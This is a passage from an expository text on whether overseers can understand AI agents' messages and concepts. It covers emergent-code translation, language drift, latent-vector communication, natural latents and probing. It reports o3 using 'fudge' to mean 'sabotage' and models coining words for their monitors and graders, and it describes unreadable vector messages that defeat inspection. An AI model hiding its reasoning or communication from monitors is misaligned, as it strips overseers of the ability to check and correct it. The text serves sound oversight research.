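BLEU measures, from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human-written caption. The CLIP score measures how well a text fits a photograph, as judged by a model trained on images and captions. Messages from untrained agents produced lower scores, 0.07 on BLEU and 0.151 on CLIP, so the program did extract some information from the trained agents' codes. But the best translations covered less than a third of the distance from 0.151 to 0.29, the CLIP score of real captions. Some of the shortfall comes from the method, since it scored only 5.65 on BLEU when translating Chinese captions, for which it had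 less data.

The codes from the game with animals of any kind translated worst and had the most varied messages. This went against Levy and colleagues' expectation that more demanding games would produce codes that were easier to translate.

The translations usually named the main object but sometimes added things that were not there. One ended with "and a mouse" although the photograph showed no mouse. The researchers think the program was padding its sentences to the usual length of a caption. An invented detail in a fluent sentence could mislead O more than an obvious gap would.

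Levy and colleagues also trained agents on the same game several times from different random starting points. How well a photograph's message translated for one pair of agents did not predict how well it translated for another. A dictionary for A and B may therefore be useless for the next pair, even if the department trains both pairs the same way.

A deeper problem is that the scores compare the translation with the photograph rather than with what the message told the receiver. When all ten photographs showed giraffes, the word "giraffe" could not have helped the receiver. The researchers suspect that these agents relied on features such as the angle, the background and the size of the object. Yet the translations of their messages received the second-best BLEU score. The program could have learned that certain messages accompany giraffe photographs and produced a typical giraffe caption,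 which would describe the photograph correctly but misstate what the message meant.

### Ordinary words in changed senses

Language-model agents start with English, but further training can change how they use it. In one common kind of training, the model writes out its reasoning and then an answer, and is rewarded only for a correct answer, so the words in the reasoning don't have to keep their usual meanings. Researchers call the resulting change *language drift*.

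Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measured drift with the same divergence that belief matching uses. For each task, they compared the reasoning and answers that people would write with those that the model writes, and averaged the divergence over tasks. They proved three results:

- Training that rewards only correct answers allows unlimited drift, because the reasoning can change in any way that leaves the answers correct.
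- Training on a fixed set of written examples keeps drift below some limit, because the model has to stay close to the examples.
- Any cap on drift lowers the highest reward that the model can reach.

The last result depends on how drift is defined, so it does not show that readable reasoning must reduce performance. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never gave them would have infinite drift even if it reasoned in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model copied people's faulty reasoning on a hard problem and still got the right answer, the reasoning would have changed its meaning. They did not establish how much reward a model would lose under a particular cap on drift, so a department may be able to keep its agents' messages readable with little loss of reward.

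In one of the paper's examples, a small model trained on school mathematics confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The paper also cites a 2020 study by Lazaridou and colleagues in which words changed meaning while language models played signalling games. In the paper's own experiments, meanings drifted differently across separate training runs on the same model and data. An overseer therefore can't rely on a second agent with the same training to understand the first.

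Several remedies have had mixed results. According to Sullivan and Koller, DeepSeek found that its R1-Zero model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance.

For the later model R1, DeepSeek added training on readable examples. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, which covers 14 models, found that both R1 and R1-Zero often wrote nonsensical phrases in their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Commenters on the forum post *The Unintelligibility Is Ours* quote the paper's average illegibility scores as 4.59 for R1-Zero and 4.30 for R1, a small improvement. One commenter doubts the figure for R1, whose reasoning he had usually found easy to read.

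A remedy can also backfire. In the same discussion, a researcher who had studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3 said that its strings of repeated words, such as "disclaim disclaim illusions", came largely from safety training, which acted directly on the written reasoning.

A penalty on unusual wording would in any case miss the change that matters most to O, a shift in what B means by "authorised", because the word is normal in a message about payments.

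In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, found that o3 used some ordinary words in unusual senses. According to Schoenegger and colleagues, o3 consistently wrote "fudge" where it meant "sabotage".

OpenAI published a follow-up in March 2026, *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya. They compared the model at successive stages of training and sorted uses of selected words by what each use referred to. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first but became more common as training continued, and they increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be monitoring or grading the model. The researchers found these words only after extensive manual review, because each looks harmless by itself. They also cite an observation by METR, which evaluates AI models, that GPT-5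 seemed to use "Redwood", the name of one AI safety organisation, for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation.

Researchers still disagree about whether the stranger words mean anything. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often in some of o3's reasoning as in ordinary web text. Some participants in the forum discussion suggested that such words are a private shorthand, others that they drifted in because nothing discouraged their use, and others that they are useless leftovers of training. Sullivan and Koller cite a finding that removing the illegible passages made models considerably less accurate, which suggests that the passages help the models reach correct answers. But cutting a whole passage may also remove useful steps, so deleting only the strange words would be a better test.

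Newer models may not write more plainly than older ones. In a test by Apollo quoted in the discussion, 0.55 per cent of GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning was in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016 per cent of GPT-5's. The foreign words often fitted the meaning of the English sentences around them.

O can investigate a familiar word by treating it as an unknown symbol and recording when B uses it. Suppose B applies "authorised" to every party that O has authorised and to half of the parties that O has not. If the two groups are equally large, O should be only two-thirds confident that a party B calls "authorised" has been authorised, whereas an overseer who relied on the word's ordinary meaning would be certain.

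### Messages made of vectors

Before a language model writes each word, its last layer produces a vector called a *hidden state*, which determines how likely each possible next word is. An ordinary message contains only the chosen words. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Interlat, a system that sends the hidden states instead.

1. The sender writes a plan, and the program saves the hidden state from just before each word.
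2. A small additional network adjusts these vectors, and the program inserts them into the receiver's input where words would normally go.
3. The receiver learns to act on the vectors. Its training favours correct actions and a different response to vectors from an unrelated task. It also keeps the receiver close to what it would do with the written plan, so that it doesn't respond differently just by producing odd words.

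The researchers then trained a sender to produce much shorter messages. The sender feeds each vector back into itself without turning it into a word. Messages of eight vectors still worked reasonably well and made communication up to 24 times faster.

Du and colleagues tested the full-length messages on simulated household tasks. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar tasks that three receivers of different sizes completed:

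| What the receiver gets | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.9 |
| The written plan in their place | 47.3 | 62.4 | 60.8 |
| Hidden states from another task | 47.0 | 61.9 | 63.4 |
| No message | 44.0 | 62.2 | 58.4 |
| A written plan, after training on such plans | 50.8 | 64.9 | 70.8 |

The last row is the fairest comparison with text. Hidden states scored nearly seven points higher than that row for the smallest model, but less than one point higher for the other two. On a set of mathematics problems, the model trained on written plans got 38.4 per cent correct overall, against 36.9 with hidden states, although hidden states did slightly better on the hardest problems. Speed is therefore a stronger reason than accuracy for sending vectors.

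*The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, explains why sending vectors is more efficient than sending text. Much of a written message only keeps the sentences grammatical, and the sender has to produce the message one word at a time. Sending vectors also avoids converting internal states into words and back. But people can't read the vectors, and the individual numbers in them have no straightforward meaning.

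O would therefore lose the readable log. Software could check whether a message had the right number of vectors but not whether it contained an approval. O also could not inspect a message before allowing B to act on it. O could still test B's understanding of "authorised" on shared cases, because that test needs only B's verdicts.

The sender's output layer can recover most of the written plan from a full-length message, because each hidden state determines how likely each next word was. But the plan may leave out something that the receiver used. Replacing the hidden states with the plan lowered success by 3 to 10 points, though the drop may also be because receivers trained on hidden states read text less well. The shortened messages never had a written version, so there is no plan to recover.

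Belief matching does not need one, and it produced useful translations of 64-number vectors in the colour and bird games. Eight hidden states from Llama 3.1 8B contain 32,768 numbers and may describe a whole plan, so a fixed list of short phrases is unlikely to be enough. The weak results in the driving game also give little reason to expect it to work on long tasks.

### Testing a translation

A good translation should let its reader predict what the receiver will do. O can test this by showing somebody the translated messages without the cases and asking whether B will hold or release each case. As with agreement between raters, some answers will be right by chance. If B releases 70 per cent of cases, always answering "release" scores 70 per cent, so a translation that raises the score to 74 per cent improves the reader's predictions very little.

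O can also give B the translation in place of the original message and see how well B still performs. If B reads only the code, a program first has to convert the translation back. Levy and colleagues suggest this kind of test as future work, with the receiver judging how much of a message survives a trip into English and back. We can express the result as the share of the message's benefit that remains:

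(success with the translation − success with no message) / (success with the original − success with no message)

If we treat Interlat's written plans as translations of the hidden states, they preserved 24 per cent of the benefit for the smallest model, 8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 19 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. These figures may be too low, for the same reason that the drop in success is hard to interpret.

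The test should also include deliberately wrong translations. In the driving game, pairs of agents with a common code completed 71 per cent of their journeys. When Andreas and colleagues paired an agent with a recording of a human player, the rate was 67 per cent with belief matching and 64 per cent with translations chosen at random. On completed journeys alone, belief matching looked only slightly better than random translation. In a similar check for Interlat, hidden states from the wrong task still raised Llama's success by 5 points over no message, so that part of the benefit did not depend on what the message was about.

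Substitution, like the round trip between network data models, does not detect a consistent swap, such as "hold" for "release" in both directions of the translation. A person who predicts B's actions from the English will expose the swap, because their predictions will be wrong every time.

The translation of "hexagon" as "few", which leads to the right action through a false belief, can still pass both tests. O can catch this with the test that Andreas and colleagues used, in which a reader sees the translation and two situations and says which one the sender was in. The two situations should differ in a way that matters to O but not to B's next action, such as a large refund and an address change, both of which B would hold.

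## Comparing the concepts inside the agents

A tested translation covers only the messages that A sends, but A's decisions may depend on distinctions that A never expresses in them. O can also ask whether O's concept can be computed from something inside A, and whether A's concept can be computed from something inside O. Quine's indeterminacy gives a reason to doubt that they can, because two agents can predict the same observations using different internal mechanisms.

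### Two explanations of the same records

O and A both follow two logs about production, the server that customers use. X₁ records customers' complaints, and X₂ records the server's errors. Days with many complaints tend to be days with many errors. O explains this connection with a hidden variable, whether production is down. A learned from data to predict the logs, and its hidden variable may be something nobody has named. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) asked when one party can be certain that its own hidden variable is a function of the other's, without knowing what the other's is.

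Their answer uses two conditions on a hidden variable Λ:

- *Mediation*: once we know Λ, neither record tells us anything more about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: each record alone is enough to work out Λ, so Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a container. We can estimate it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, learning the detailed state of one portion gives us almost no further information about a distant one.

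To measure how far one variable determines another, they use *conditional entropy*:

H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x)

This is the average uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains once we know X. It is 0 if X determines Y, and 1 if Y is a fair coin flip unrelated to X.

Now let S be 1 if production is down and 0 if it is up. The complaints log shows S and whether anyone complained about billing, N₁. The error log shows S and whether there was a disk warning, N₂. So X₁ = (S, N₁) and X₂ = (S, N₂). To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that S, N₁ and N₂ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. S is a natural latent, because we can read it off either log, and once we know it, only the unrelated N₁ and N₂ remain. Here are some variables that A might have instead:

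| A's hidden variable | Satisfies mediation | Uncertainty about S, given A's variable | Uncertainty about A's variable, given S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − S | yes | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| (S, N₁) | yes | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| (S, N₁, N₂) | yes | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| whether S equals N₁ | no | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Every variable in the table that explains the connection between the logs also determines S, even if it contains irrelevant details as well.

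### Why the translation has to exist

The pattern in the table is a theorem. If Λ satisfies mediation and R satisfies redundancy, then Λ determines R. Mediation means that Λ contains all the information the two records share. Redundancy means that R can be determined from either record alone, so R is part of that shared information and Λ must contain it.

In symbols, take any value λ of Λ and any value r of R. R equals r exactly when f₁(X₁) = r, and also exactly when f₂(X₂) = r. Therefore

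P(R = r | λ) = P(f₁(X₁) = r and f₂(X₂) = r | λ)
= P(f₁(X₁) = r | λ) × P(f₂(X₂) = r | λ)
= P(R = r | λ)²

The second line follows from mediation. Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so knowing λ settles whether R equals r.

If O's variable is a natural latent and A's satisfies mediation, O's variable is a function of A's. If A's variable is also a natural latent, each variable is a function of the other.

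Wentworth and Lorell also proved that no weaker condition gives O this guarantee. A could use the whole complaints log, X₁, as its hidden variable. X₁ trivially satisfies mediation, because once we know X₁, X₂ adds no information about it. To be a function of whatever A uses, O's variable must therefore be a function of X₁. A could equally have used X₂, so O's variable must also be a function of X₂, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

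### When there is no natural latent

Two related observations may have no natural latent. Suppose two automatic fraud checks each flag half of all payments and agree on 90 per cent of them. All four combinations of verdicts occur, so any variable that we could work out from either check alone would have the same value for all four. A constant like this cannot explain why the checks usually agree.

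In that case, two agents can predict the checks equally well without sharing a concept. Agent A might treat a payment as suspicious if the first check flags it, and agent B if the second does. Both variables satisfy mediation, but they differ on one payment in ten, and knowing one leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the other.

Most useful cases lie between these two examples. Wentworth and Lorell describe Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails won, and repeats the exercise. She starts out thinking that every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once we know it. The first winner satisfies redundancy only approximately, since on average the second batch of flips leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. With errors ε_med and ε_red in the two conditions, the theorem becomes

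H(R | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

so the bias determines the winner to within 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. A more careful calculation brings this down to 0.058.

Nearly all of that error comes from coins within about 0.03 of even, for which the winner remains almost completely uncertain. The average error can therefore be small despite total failure on borderline cases, which are often the ones O cares about. The problem is worse for rare terms. If 2 per cent of cases are high-risk, the term has only 0.14 bits of entropy, so a bound of 0.12 bits guarantees very little.

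### What the guarantee depends on

The theorem assumes that two parties assign the same probability to every combination of the two observations, though they may disagree about everything else. O and A might meet this condition in ordinary weeks but expect quite different logs during a cyberattack.

The agents also have to divide the evidence in the same way. Suppose A puts every sign of an outage, from either log, in one group and only disk warnings in the other. The two groups are then unrelated, so A needs no variable for S. With many observations, the division also affects the error, because the proven bound grows with the number of separate observations. Wentworth and Lorell advise treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two batches of 500.

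Redundancy is the hardest condition for policy terms to meet. An outage leaves traces in many places, but "authorised" depends on a rule that O made and on one delegation log. If the department also issued badges only to authorised parties, A could use the badge register as a second record of who is authorised.

Even when every condition holds, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. It doesn't provide the translation or identify which word expresses the concept. For example, an agent with the variable 1 − S, in the first row of the table, has the right concept but marks an outage with 0. Wentworth and Lorell accept that agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

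### Representations that match up to a simple transformation

A function that exists may still be too complicated to find. Geoffrey Roeder, Luke Metz and Diederik Kingma proved in 2021 that for a large class of models it has to be linear, which means that one matrix of numbers converts either model's vectors into the other's. A language model gives the next word y, after text x, a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Here f(x) is the model's hidden state for the text, and g(y) is a fixed vector for the word. Comparing y with some reference word y₀ gives

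log [p(y | x) / p(y₀ | x)] = f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀))

If a second model with vectors f′ and g′ always gives the same probabilities as the first, then f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)) = f′(x) · (g′(y) − g′(y₀)) for every text and word. When the vectors contain d numbers, d sufficiently different words give d equations that we can solve for f(x). The solution is a fixed matrix times f′(x).

Real models never give exactly the same probabilities. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) shows that two models can give almost identical probabilities and still represent their inputs quite differently.

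A linear map can also stretch some directions more than others, so two models related by one may differ in which cases they represent as most alike. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses what determines this in two simple settings. In the first, a linear network compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network's best solutions all differ by invertible linear maps, and under an idealised form of training, the random starting values determine how much those maps stretch. A penalty on large weights removes this difference, but more data does not. In the second setting, the distances between inputs all ended up in the same order for learners with two different training objectives, although the distances themselves differed. Several of the predictions failed when the researchers tested them on trained networks outside these settings. Similar training is therefore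 a weak reason for O to assume that two agents' vectors are directly comparable.

### Whether models converge

Many researchers expect more agreement than such proofs guarantee. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, holds that as models improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, whatever data they learn from. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but notes that different similarity measures give inconsistent results.

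Some of the best evidence comes from translating between models without giving the translator both models' versions of any text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for embeddings, the vectors that represent whole texts in a search system. They trained each translator on one model's vectors for a million texts and another model's vectors for a million different texts. The translator learned to produce vectors that looked typical of the second model, preserved the similarities between texts, and returned to the original when translated back. When the researchers compared each translation with 8,192 candidate vectors, the closest one was correct 82 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the models.

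The translators did not always work as well on new kinds of text. One, which translated from a model called GTR to one called E5, found the right match 84 per cent of the time on text like its training data, 53 per cent on tweets and 1 per cent on medical records. A department's case files may differ just as much from the training data.

Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone*, tried the same with images and text, without using paired examples. Their method sorts each model's vectors into 30 clusters, matches the clusters by their pattern of similarities to one another, and then rotates one set of vectors to fit the other. On average, 15.4 per cent of the candidate captions ended up closer to an image than its true match did, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The method therefore places an image in roughly the right area, but rarely closest to the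 right caption. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with their captions, the figure is 0.06 per cent.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think the evidence supports only coarse agreement of this kind. The original study had listed each item's ten nearest neighbours in an image model and in a language model, and counted how many appeared on both lists. The overlap was 13.5 per cent with 1,024 items and 0.8 per cent with 15 million. When the set contained more cars, a car's nearest neighbours in the image model were cars in the same pose, while those in the language model were captions about the same make.

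Shi and colleagues point out that this comparison also makes the test far stricter for the larger collection, because ten neighbours are roughly the closest 1 per cent of 1,024 items but a tiny fraction of 1 per cent of 15 million. Overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew with the collection. That stability supports agreement about broad groups, but agreement about fine distinctions is still missing.

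Whether models share an overall structure is less settled. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger models score as more similar partly because they have more dimensions and more layers to compare. They corrected for this by shuffling the items and measuring how much similarity remained by chance. After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured using all the similarities at once, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured using neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them.

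Shi and colleagues replied that the correction can create this result, because it takes the best score over all pairs of layers before adjusting for chance. In one family of models, it turned a correlation of 0.68 into −0.85. The upward trend remained at layers fixed in advance, so they regard overall convergence as an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found agreement on a larger scale by linking all the items into one network through their shortest connections. But according to Shi and colleagues, about 88 per cent of the links the models shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so this result largely repeats the finding of local agreement.

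O has reason to be cautious whichever side is right, because two models can agree on all the broad categories and still disagree about which cases count as "high-risk". Any sensible representation would place a £90 refund and a £110 refund close together, yet the policy may treat them differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds a philosophical objection, that models may converge because certain structures are useful to all of them, without converging on reality itself.

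### Finding out whether an agent uses a concept

A more direct method is to look for one particular concept. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a label from a model's internal vectors. Suppose a probe finds a direction in A's vectors that separates requests by B from requests by C. B is authorised and has received a task, while neither is true of C, so the direction could stand for either property. Requests by D distinguish the two, because D has received a task but is not authorised. If they fall on B's side, the direction fits the looser reading, that the agent has received a task.

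The probe shows that the information is present, but A might not use it. As with messages, O can test this with an *intervention*, which changes only the vector. O could move the vector for D's request to C's side and see whether A now refuses to hand over the file. If A refuses, its decision depends on that direction.

The two kinds of test can produce different results. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, trained probes on one language model to predict whether it would answer a problem correctly, then applied them to other models. The probes were right 66 per cent of the time. Removing the information they relied on changed only 1.5 to 5.5 per cent of answers, and Usama and Chang concluded that the models share the information but hardly use it. This conclusion is uncertain, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 per cent of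 the time, and a probe that barely beats this may have identified the wrong information to remove. The paper also gives a reason to be cautious about similarity scores, since untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 and trained ones only 0.612.

Probes can also impose the researcher's categories. A probe trained on human labels may succeed by combining information that the model itself never groups together. Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, avoided this by training their probe only on a yes-or-no task, such as whether a phrase names an entity. The probe sorted phrases into 32 unlabelled classes to do this, and they examined which phrases landed together. People had their own group in ELMo, an early language model, but shared groups with places and nationalities in BERT, another early model. A probe trained directly on the human categories scored 0.87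 out of 1 at recovering them from BERT, while the groups that emerged without those labels scored only 0.48 at matching them. O could run the same kind of test by training a probe to predict only whether A hands over a file, then checking whether D lands in the same class as B.

### Interpretability as sound translation

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, combine translation and decisions in one definition. Let m be the rule by which the agent gets from its internal description x to a decision, h the rule by which a person decides, and τ a translation from the agent's terms into the person's. The agent is interpretable to that person if

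τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every x

The requirement is that translating the agent's decision gives the same result as translating its description of the case and letting the person decide. The requirement fails for D if A describes the delegations accurately and hands over the file, because O would refuse to hand it over if given the same description.

A translation is *sound* if a term and its translation apply to the same objects. Translating "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not, because some red things are not ones.

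Checking every input is infeasible, because a hundred yes-or-no features have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Barbiero and colleagues propose checking a small set of concepts that preserves everything relevant to the decision. Ten yes-or-no concepts would have only 1,024 combinations. But someone has to establish that the set leaves out nothing relevant. If it records that a party has received a task but not where the chain began, B and D look identical, and one check on B appears to cover both.

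### Concepts for which the overseer has no word

All these tests start with a concept that O can name or at least recognise, but an agent may also have useful concepts that nobody has named. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) that people and models need new words for these concepts. To train such a word, they add it to the model's vocabulary and adjust only its vector until using the word in a request produces answers with the desired property. They trained one word that controls the length of answers and another that makes answers more varied.

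In a follow-up the same year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues asked models to explain their new words in ordinary language. They tested each explanation by substituting it for the word in a request and checking whether it had the same effect. Some explanations contained what they call machine-only synonyms, words that a person would think unrelated to the new word but that have a similar effect on the model. An explanation can therefore pass the test and still mislead O, who reads those words in their usual sense.

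People can also learn a machine's concept without having a word for it. Lisa Schut and colleagues, in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), looked for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal vectors for directions that separate the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept a concept only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples, and if it was more characteristic of AlphaZero's games than of human ones. Four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, then tried new ones. All four scored higher on the new positions, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

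Four players are too few to say how well the method works in general, and there was no comparison group that studied other positions. The scores also measure only whether a player finds AlphaZero's move, and a grandmaster could find it for a different reason, much as B can treat a case correctly while misreading A's signal.

*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) offers an explanation of why a few examples can be enough. On this account, the learner rebuilds the concept from the examples, and needs fewer of them when the two parties have more experience in common. Someone who has never seen an avocado can learn the concept from one or two because they already know fruit, while explaining "horse" to people who have no horses takes far more. Grandmasters may need only a few examples from AlphaZero because they share a great deal of chess with it. An overseer who rarely reads case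 files may need many more examples than a colleague who handles them daily.

### When an agent replaces its model of the world

A concept that O and A share today may be missing from A's later model of the world. Peter de Blanc described this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). An agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the goal may refer to nothing in the new model, and the agent has to reinterpret the goal before it can plan.

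Suppose O tells A to keep production up, and A's model has two states, "up" and "down". The department then starts running the software as two copies on a changing pool of machines. A's new model has states for two, one or no copies running, but it has no machine called production. Two copies presumably count as "up" and none as "down", but the instruction doesn't cover the case where one copy is running.

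De Blanc proposed looking for a map between the states of the two models that makes the effects of the agent's actions match as closely as possible. The map may be probabilistic. If "one copy running" responds to A's actions mostly as "up" used to, the map might treat it as 80 per cent "up", and the state would get 80 per cent of the value that A gave to "up". The procedure preserves how states respond to actions, but O might care only about whether customers can still pay. And if two states in the new model respond identically to every action, the procedure has no basis for choosing which one takes over the old state's value.

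Natural latents offer some protection when an agent replaces its model. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use them to choose concepts that will carry over to the next theory. If the old model predicted two observations correctly, and the new model explains the whole connection between them, then the new model's variables determine any natural latent of the old one. This protection covers only observations on which the two models agree, and agents usually replace a model because it predicted something badly.

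Hu treats such changes as a normal part of having concepts, and gives Pluto's loss of planet status as an example. In Hu's scheme, each new piece of experience goes to the concept that can describe it most briefly. This may suit an agent organising its knowledge, but it would be a poor way to interpret a policy. A new kind of payment might be described most briefly as a refund, even though O wants it to have the stricter checks that apply to purchases. When A can't tell whether the old term covers a case, as with one copy running, it should ask O to decide.
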